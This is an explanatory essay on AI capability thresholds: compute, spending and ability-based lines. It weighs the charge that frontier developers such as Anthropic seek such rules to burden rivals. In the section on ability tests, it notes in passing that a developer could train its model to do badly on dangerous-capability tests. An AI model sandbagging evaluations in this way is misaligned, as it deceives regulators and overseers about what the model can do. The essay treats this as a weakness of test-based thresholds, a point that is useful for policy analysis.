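# Capability thresholds in AI regulation and the charge that leading developers use them against rivals

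## The accusation and how it can be tested

A capability threshold is a line in a law or company policy above which an AI model, or the company that develops it, takes on extra duties because of what the model can do. These duties may include publishing a safety plan, giving outside testers access or guarding the model against theft. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed such a threshold in November 2026. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that his plan would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a set level of ability if its safety and security fell short of the standard for that level. Ability is hard to measure, so lawmakers often use a stand-in. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, and a company-size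 threshold is based on the developer's revenue or research spending.

Capability thresholds apply mostly to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. These include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of these companies have themselves asked for such rules, which has started a long dispute. Critics say that a leading developer asks for a threshold after crossing it, so that the burden falls on the companies behind it. They call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The developers answer that the rules they want fall mainly on themselves.

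Two practices that make a lead in AI hard to keep come up throughout the dispute. One is the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Customers can run such a model on their own machines, adapt it to special tasks and pay less for it, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains. Third parties can also remove its refusals of harmful requests. The other practice is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability. A company can do this with a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers.

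A rule worded the same for everyone can still burden these competitors very differently. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it.

### The exchange of October 2025

The best-known version of the accusation was a reply to a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark spoke at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published the text on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In it, he compares people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that the shapes turn out to be real creatures when the light goes on, and he says he is "deeply afraid". Anthropic's newest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had shown more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier models,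 and AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

His request was modest. He said the public should force AI companies to share data on jobs, on mental health and child safety, and on systems that misbehave. In the talk he proposed no licence, no threshold and no duty aimed at smaller companies. But he also said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", a remark that a suspicious reader could seize on.

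David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X the next day. His post quoted Clark's post sharing the essay, according to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025). Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

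Sacks's remark about the states refers to an earlier dispute. Earlier in 2025, the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) describes as part of the background to the post. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Anthropic called it "too blunt". After it failed in Congress, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law on transparency at the largest AI developers. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) notes that no other major AI lab did so. Sacks therefore had some grounds for singling out Anthropic, whether or not "frenzy" was a fair description.

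Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive replied at greater length on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He did not name Sacks but was plainly responding to him. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but had backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers, and they were among its most important.

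If the exemption works as Amodei described, it is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. He also put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $7 billion, fourteen times the exemption's revenue cutoff, so the law clearly covered Anthropic. The argument that start-ups are Anthropic's customers is weaker. It holds for start-ups that build products on Claude, but those that train their own models are competitors, and Anthropic could well gain from their troubles.

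### Four claims in one

By 2026, Sacks and others had expanded the accusation beyond its original two sentences on X. Sacks returned to it in July, during a dispute over Chinese open-weight models, and again in September, in a post telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints the September post. According to Kahn's summary in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and so gets rid of start-ups and open-source models. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, compared this to makers of new drugs designing the approval process for generic copies and making it so costly that no generic ever reaches the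 market. He argued that a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, cannot staff a complicated compliance system.

The strongest form of the accusation does not depend on anyone lying about the risks. A developer spends billions to reach a new level of capability before its rivals and before any rules apply. It then announces that this level is dangerous, which may be true, and asks the government to require tests and safeguards from everyone who reaches it. The developer already has them, but a company a year behind has to build them before it can sell anything, and the publisher of an open-weight model may be unable to provide some of them.

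Exempting small companies does not fully answer the accusation either. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected in November 2026 to rules aimed only at frontier labs that can afford large legal teams. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that such rules let incumbents write the requirements and then keep competitors out. By this argument, a start-up that outgrows the exemption faces requirements that its largest competitors helped draft.

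The story combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- The demand for rules follows the developer's own arrival at a capability tier, meaning a step in model ability that the developer treats as a new class, with its own safeguards or terms of access.
- The line catches the developer's rivals.
- The developer already does what the rule would require, so that the rule costs it little.
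- The developer's motive is commercial.

Anthropic has disputed the claim about rivals most directly. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53 and a testing process that Anthropic had advocated to the White House and to CAISI, the federal government's centre for AI standards and testing. That process would put frontier models through harder tests than other models.

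Whether this helps challengers depends on whether the threshold moves. If it is tied to the best current models, it rises as they improve, so companies behind the leader stay below it. If it is set at a fixed level of ability, each follower eventually reaches it, after the leader has already passed it. Amodei's post has elements of both approaches, since he also welcomed testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier.

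### What "capture" means

People use "regulatory capture" to describe two different processes. In one, a legislature sets up an agency to restrain an industry, and over the years the agency comes to serve the industry, perhaps because its officials depend on the companies for information or hope to work for them later. In the other, companies ask for a rule from the start because they expect it to favour them, a possibility central to the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation. Showing that an agency has come to serve an industry takes a long record of its decisions. Evidence that an industry sought a rule for its own benefit comes from who asked for it, who wrote the drafts and whom the final text covers.

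Sacks's October 2025 charge was about rules that a company had sought. No federal agency approved AI models before release at the time, so there was no such agency to capture. In August 2026, however, he attacked a plan for an AI testing body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American securities brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. He predicted, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, that "it will become pure regulatory capture". Nobody can check that prediction until the body exists. The cases from 2023 to 2026 are mostly proposals and recent laws. We can learn a fair amount from them about who sought which rule, but very little about how a future regulator would behave.

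A rule can also favour big companies and still be a good rule. Kahn gives the example of food-safety law, which large restaurant chains probably find easier to comply with than family businesses do. The law may reduce the number of restaurants somewhat, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000, and the public is better off with the law. So showing that Anthropic can comply with a duty more easily than a start-up establishes only that Anthropic has an advantage. To show capture, a critic also has to argue that the rule does too little for the public to justify that advantage, or that a rule less hard on rivals would protect the public as well. Miller's generic-drug example is persuasive because the approval process he imagines is so onerous that it keeps every competitor out.

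### Why motive is hard to prove

The claim about motive attracts the most attention and is the hardest to settle. A developer that believes its models are dangerous will ask for tests of dangerous models, and so will one that wants to slow its rivals. The request alone therefore doesn't show which motive a developer has. Evidence can distinguish the two only where they would lead a developer to act differently.

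Testimony does not help much either. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one journalist's impression, but it is reasonable, and several critics of the industry share it. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of these views on safety are "very genuinely held", but warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxieties.

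Anthropic's defenders and critics often have interests of their own. Reid Hoffman, who called it "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that has invested in it, as Nolan notes. Axios asked whether Sacks could fairly complain of regulatory capture, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed Silicon Valley interests. It also asked whether it was proper for Anthropic to talk about fear while raising and spending billions to advance AI.

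A sincere warning can benefit the company that gives it. It may lead to rules that burden competitors more than the company itself, or make the company's product sound powerful. It can also help with hiring. Axios suggested that Anthropic's policy work might attract researchers who put safety first, in which case the company's conviction and its commercial advantage would grow together. The safety commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, agreed that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried but still called its mission hypocritical, because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on while it builds AI. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his own company was winning it.

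A further difficulty is that a company's chief executive may mean every word of an essay while its lobbyists seek something narrower. Sacks alleged this about Anthropic after Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026, contrasting "Dario's high-minded words" with what he called the "mercenary deeds" of the company's political staff. Such an allegation can at least be checked against the drafts and amendments that lobbyists leave behind.

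A developer's motives do not determine whether its warnings are true or the rules it supports are wise. They matter mainly when outsiders cannot verify its advice and must decide how far to discount it. The practical way to test motives is to examine the developer's conduct, especially conduct that a self-interested company would have avoided.

### Four questions for each case

One test is when the developer asked for the threshold, relative to its own progress. The accusation is stronger if the company asked only after crossing the threshold, and stronger still if it had opposed or ignored a similar rule before then. The accusation is weaker if the company asked before reaching the threshold. Late timing alone is fairly weak evidence, because the company that first builds a dangerous model is also likely to be the first to see the danger. The test should use the date of the specific proposal,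 since general expressions of concern about AI go back many years and would make almost any demand look early.

The next question is which companies were above the threshold on that date. The threshold supports the critics if it covers smaller challengers or gives open-weight publishers a duty they cannot perform, and it supports the developer if it covers only that developer and companies of similar or greater means. The SB 53 exemption, as Amodei describes it, supports the developer. The date matters because a fixed threshold can cover three companies when a legislature adopts it and a dozen two years later. A case may therefore look harmless to rivals at adoption and still give some support to the worry about followers.

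One way to test the accusation is to compare how much a proposed rule would add to what the developer already does with how much it would add for its rivals. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators (outside bodies that test a developer's models or review its safety work) access like that of employees, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Such a law would add little to what Anthropic had already promised, which fits the accusation. His November proposal for a waiting period counts against it. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic was trying out a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help to improve the next generation, while Amodei asked for a legal minimum of about 60 to 90 days. That law would make Anthropic wait much longer than it did in its own trial.

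Any such comparison needs two corrections. First, a company that turns its voluntary practice into law gives up the freedom to drop it later, which is a real loss even if nothing changes on the first day. Second, the same compliance cost is a heavier burden on a smaller company. If compliance cost every covered developer $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company at the $500 million line and about 0.14 per cent from one with revenue of $7 billion.

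Sincere and self-interested companies should differ most clearly in whether they keep their position when it hurts them. The accusation is stronger if a developer softens its demand once the rule threatens its own releases, or if its lobbyists seek exceptions that its public statements do not mention. It is weaker if the developer holds to the demand despite losing revenue, government contracts or political favour. Anthropic had something to lose in 2025. Axios judged that its regulatory efforts would not help it in Washington under Trump, and Amodei said that it had given up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Such losses are not conclusive, because a company may accept a loss this year for a rule that protects it for ten. The refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies also makes it harder for some possible rivals to distil Claude.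 The strongest evidence against the accusation is a loss that leaves the developer worse off against its competitors, with no prospect that the rule will later make up for it.

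## How capability thresholds are set

LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists treating the most advanced systems as a special category among the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. The disagreement is over how to define that category. Which companies a threshold covers depends on what it measures, and the same company can be above a compute threshold but below a company-size threshold.

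### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make the prediction better. Engineers estimate the compute this takes with a simple approximation:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is there because each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token, about two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the program calculates the correction. N includes only active parameters because many recent models use just part of the network for each token.

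For a hypothetical model with 49 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training text, the formula gives 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or about 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly below 10^25, the threshold above which European Union law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". Training on 40 trillion tokens instead would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, though the model would probably be only a little more capable.

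According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week at full speed, so 10^25 would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week. The paper puts the cost of the computing at roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments.

The developer makes this count and can do so before training starts, because it has to plan the model's size and the amount of data anyway. A regulator can therefore ask for notice, or for better protection against theft, before the model exists. The cloud companies that rent out the chips can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing how the model works.

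Outsiders have to estimate a model's training compute when its developer doesn't disclose the parameter count and dataset size that the formula needs. The developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold both, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Where it lacks better information, the research group Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 against a true figure of 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing the model above the European threshold.

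Even the developer's own figure depends on which stages of training it has to include. After the main run, called pre-training, developers improve a model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry observers who think this later stage takes 10 to 20 per cent of total training compute. Suppose the invented model's 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP covers only pre-training. If the later stage takes 10 per cent of the total, the total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. If it takes 20 per cent, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold.

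The preamble to the European law suggests counting all of this work, including the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent when they wrote, though that reason has since weakened. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise further questions, such as whether a developer must count a failed run that it restarts from an earlier point. A legislature can settle each question, but American states could settle them differently, so that a model covered in one state would be exempt in another.

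### How a fixed line ages

Training methods improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when a legislature set its compute threshold will take only 10^25 about 2.1 years later (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

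| Years after the line is set | FLOP for the same ability, falling 3-fold a year | FLOP for the same ability, falling 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A legislature that set a threshold of 10^26 training operations to cover models with one dangerous ability would soon miss new models that had it. To keep covering them, it would have to lower the threshold every year.

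Heim and Koessler put the growth in developers' training compute at about 4-fold a year. At that pace, a company that trains with 10^25 operations today crosses 10^26 in about 1.7 years, by which time a leader that started at 10^26 is training with 10^27. To keep the threshold on the leaders alone, the legislature would have to raise it. Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling of operations per dollar about every two years as chips get cheaper, which brings more companies over a fixed threshold without making a model at that threshold any more dangerous.

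So a fixed compute threshold becomes too high for its original purpose and also too low to single out frontier models. Heim and Koessler describe both pressures but do not say which should take priority, and I doubt there is a general answer.

Where a capability threshold should be set depends on the danger it addresses. If the concern is that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the threshold should cover any model with that ability, including those built by start-ups and university groups. A threshold meant to catch abilities nobody has seen before should rise as the leading models improve and exempt the rest.

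Counts of existing models indicate how many developers a compute threshold could cover. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the 33, and nine other developers, including Meta, Mistral, Huawei and Saudi Aramco, had made the other 14. Only Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was more speculative.

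The number of models above compute thresholds is forecast to grow rapidly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its central projection for the start of 2030 is more than 200. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028. The number of covered developers would grow more slowly, because one company may release several models a year.

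### Ability that the count misses

A developer can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to the compute counted toward a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several. Distillation lets a company build a model of comparable ability with much less compute, because the new model learns from the outputs of a larger one that has already been trained. A compute threshold can then cover the company that trained the original and miss the one that copied it, which is the reverse of what critics of leading developers fear.

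Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, so someone who downloads an open-weight model trained with 10^26 FLOP can change its behaviour with under 10^24. A law that counts only the compute used for fine-tuning would leave a person who removes the model's safeguards far below the threshold, while one that also counts the original training would put everyone who adapts the model above it, including a small firm that fine-tunes it to sort invoices.

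Compute used at run time is even harder to fit in, because a training threshold doesn't count it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it gets more time. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. If the invented model with 49 billion parameters generated a million tokens on one hard question, it would use about 10^17 FLOP, roughly one ninety-millionth of its training compute.

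*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra run-time compute could make a model below the compute threshold as capable as those above it. This has limits, since a model of GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount. Counting run-time compute toward the legal threshold would create a new problem, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

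The shift also makes AI progress harder for regulators to predict. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) notes that scaling laws, the measured relations between compute and performance, let regulators roughly predict what the next big pre-training run will produce. Regulators could then prepare for it and keep the burden on the few large companies able to pay for such runs. They lose some of these advantages if progress comes from sources other than larger pre-training runs. A threshold may even speed up the shift. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an earlier post by Ball on Hyperdimensional, argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find methods that use less compute.

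### Compute as a first filter

Hooker (2024) argues against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, pointing out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether the number is right. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these problems appear in models far below either threshold. Hooker also thinks governments should specify which future risks they have in mind, since technical staff are scarce and models already in use cause harm.

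Her most striking evidence is that small models often outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates her point, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data, and Meta trained Llama-3 8B on far more text. By the 6ND formula, Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The weaker model still used more, which is awkward for anyone who treats compute as a measure of danger.

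Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute predicts a model's error rate in training, the error rate predicts its abilities, and its abilities predict the risk, but each of these relationships is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy". They defend the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models a regulator should examine, with tests then used to determine which safeguards a model needs. A first filter has to be cheap to measure, hard to fake and available before training, and compute does better on all of these than any alternative they consider. European law partly follows this plan, since a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations may argue that it poses no systemic risk.

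Under the plan, the regulator can exempt a harmless model above the threshold after its developer completes some paperwork and testing, but a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. Heim and Koessler expected such cases to remain limited because improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. The reasoning models that followed o1 weaken that assumption. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers a simpler defence, which is that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Smaller models may catch up later, but a new danger would still probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

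Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine several measures into a risk index. She led the research arm of Cohere, which competes with larger developers, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also suggests that policymakers consider a threshold that changes over time. Such a threshold would suit a smaller developer, but it would stop covering a model with a dangerous ability once enough newer models surpassed it, even if no one had found a defence.

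### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules triggered by characteristics of the developer rather than the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

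One advantage of basing thresholds on a company's spending rather than a model's properties is that companies change more slowly than models, and legislators understand spending better than training methods. Duties placed on the company can also cover dangers that can't be found by examining a single model. For example, a developer may let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its security, or run hundreds of small models together, each well below any compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Unlike a drug already on the market, a bank's safe product can quickly become dangerous if the company grows careless, so regulators oversee the whole bank.

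A company-based rule also removes the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their models, so a law that requires a safety report for each new one has to specify which changes make a model new. Under a company-based rule, the developer could report at fixed intervals on everything it trains or runs, and report any major decision in between.

Under a spending threshold, a company would report its own figures, as it does for its taxes, and could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and that with so few candidates any such trick would be obvious. Shared costs seem more likely to cause trouble. A large technology company uses the same engineers and chips for many products, and somebody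 has to decide how much of their cost belongs to general-purpose AI.

The approach does not cover a dangerous model from a company that spends little. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for one run at 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, so a developer could pay for 14 such runs and remain below $1 billion. A company that distils a rival's model could spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection. They write that if models well behind the frontier became able to help people make biological weapons, rules for large developers would still be necessary but would no longer be enough. They admit they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem, but they favour at least heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure.

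This threshold is the hardest to use against start-ups if it is set high, but it can still catch a large rival that publishes open-weight models. Legislators have also combined thresholds. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models above 10^26 FLOP only if the computing had cost at least $100 million, so that falling chip prices would not bring more models under the law. SB 53 combines the same compute threshold with its $500 million revenue threshold.

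### Testing for the dangerous ability itself

Compute and spending are stand-ins for the abilities that people fear, and a threshold could instead name such an ability directly. Developers have written thresholds of this kind into their own policies. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Many more people could then cause mass harm, and Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this.

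The process begins with a simple comparison between the new model and the last one that went through full testing. Full testing follows if the new model shows a 4-fold gain in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky fields, if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods have built up, or if the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asks for it. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra training, so a model has made a 4-fold gain if it performs as well as one trained with the old methods on four times the compute.

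In the full assessment, staff first set out the most likely routes to an attack, identifying who might attempt it, what steps they would take, and which missing skill the model might supply. They must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements after its release. If they cannot, the company treats the model as though it had reached the threshold. The company must then add safeguards, known as ASL-3, against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers, and check that the model has not reached the next threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

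Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, though it did not claim that the model had. Putting the burden of proof on the developer in this way is cautious, but it makes the decision depend on how uncertain the company is. Another company could look at the same results and feel sure enough to proceed without the safeguards.

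The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works similarly. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target without human help. The threat model is an attack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and experts investigate further where the results call for it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical", the level above, also needs them during development.

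The two policies took effect about two weeks apart but treated cyber attacks differently. Anthropic's policy set no threshold for them and listed them for continuing study, because the company did not yet know where the line should be or what safeguards it should trigger. Neither choice was obviously unreasonable. Staff also use judgement when they decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model to show what it can do, and how much help is "significant".

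A legislature would struggle to write words like these into an enforceable law. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot easily prove that it lacks one, and small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter the result. Heim and Koessler add that a developer could choose convenient tests or train its model to do badly on them. The results also come too late to govern how the developer trains the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem in the incentives, because a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under regulation.

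The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concedes that the company cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes such an argument good. If the company that wrote the threshold cannot specify the tests, a legislature probably cannot either. A legislature can require each developer to publish its own thresholds and keep to them, but a company with an existing policy would already have done most of the work, and each developer would still judge its own models.

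### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The think tank Third Way notes that European officials can also designate individual models below the figure because of what they can do. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26 and told the Secretary of Commerce to update it regularly. President Trump revoked the order, including the threshold, in January 2025.

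A numerical threshold in a statute stays fixed until the legislature changes it or authorizes an agency to do so. In federal law, the wording of that authorization has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Thresholds based on company size need the same kind of authorization, although Ball and Ramakrishnan expect them to need fewer changes. A growing company can cross a size threshold without changing its models.

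Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that would adjust automatically, always staying at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. The leading developer could still move this threshold by training a larger model.

The developers control the thresholds in their own policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026, and the last loosened the company's commitment to pause. Its threshold for AI research has changed considerably. In March 2025, the first of two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. By February 2026, the working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

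Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough. It adds that these third parties should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Governments or industry bodies would still have to choose the third parties.

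## Who gains from regulation: theory, costs and studies of lobbying

Any capability threshold gives some companies an advantage over their competitors, whether or not its drafters intended it. Three economic theories, published between 1971 and 1983, explain why a company might ask for a rule to gain that advantage. Because the theories differ on who gains and how, they also differ on what evidence would support the charge against the leading AI developers.

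### Keeping newcomers out

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), began with the power to coerce, which governments have and even the largest companies lack. He listed four things an industry might want from it: subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) and fixed prices. Subsidies seem the simplest of these, but they soon attract newcomers who claim a share. Stigler used this problem to explain the American quotas on imported oil. The quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year or more, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new one.

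He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he cited three examples. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 per cent. The number of licensed interstate trucking carriers kept falling, even though freight was growing and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates came in each year.

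In all these cases officials could keep a newcomer out. A law that only requires AI developers to publish a safety plan gives nobody that power, so Stigler's figures are a poor guide to its effects. They are more relevant to proposals like Amodei's of November 2026, under which the authorities could stop a company from deploying a model.

Stigler also argued that regulators usually treat small firms generously, at the expense of large ones, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern. They may be a concession that a large company has to make to get a rule it wants, or they may reflect legislators' sympathy for small business.

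Stigler's best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Fifty years later, an essay in ProMarket put that sentence first among the weaknesses of his article because it is overstated. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The economist Sam Peltzman accepts much of Stigler's argument in a milder form, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman thinks a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hold back competition.

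### Making rivals pay more

Stigler wrote mostly about industries acting together, but critics accuse Anthropic and other leading developers of gaining at the expense of competitors in their own industry. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when that is profitable.

They compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its rival gives up. The predator loses money at once and can only hope to recover it later. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival stays in business, because rivals with higher costs produce less. They list government regulation as one method, and note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the company that wanted it almost nothing.

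Their model has one dominant company and a group of small competitors that accept the market price. A new rule raises everyone's costs. The small competitors cut their output, which pushes up the price, and the dominant company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit. This happens when

ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small competitors' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost per unit, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticity ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and ε_s measures how strongly the small competitors expand their output in response to the same rise.

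Suppose the dominant company has half the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. The right-hand side is then 1 + 1 / (0.5 × 2) = 2, so for the company to gain, the rule must add more than twice as much to its rivals' costs as to its own. If the company has 80 per cent of the market, the required ratio rises to 3.5. A very dominant company gains less easily because its competitors are so small that raising their costs barely changes the price.

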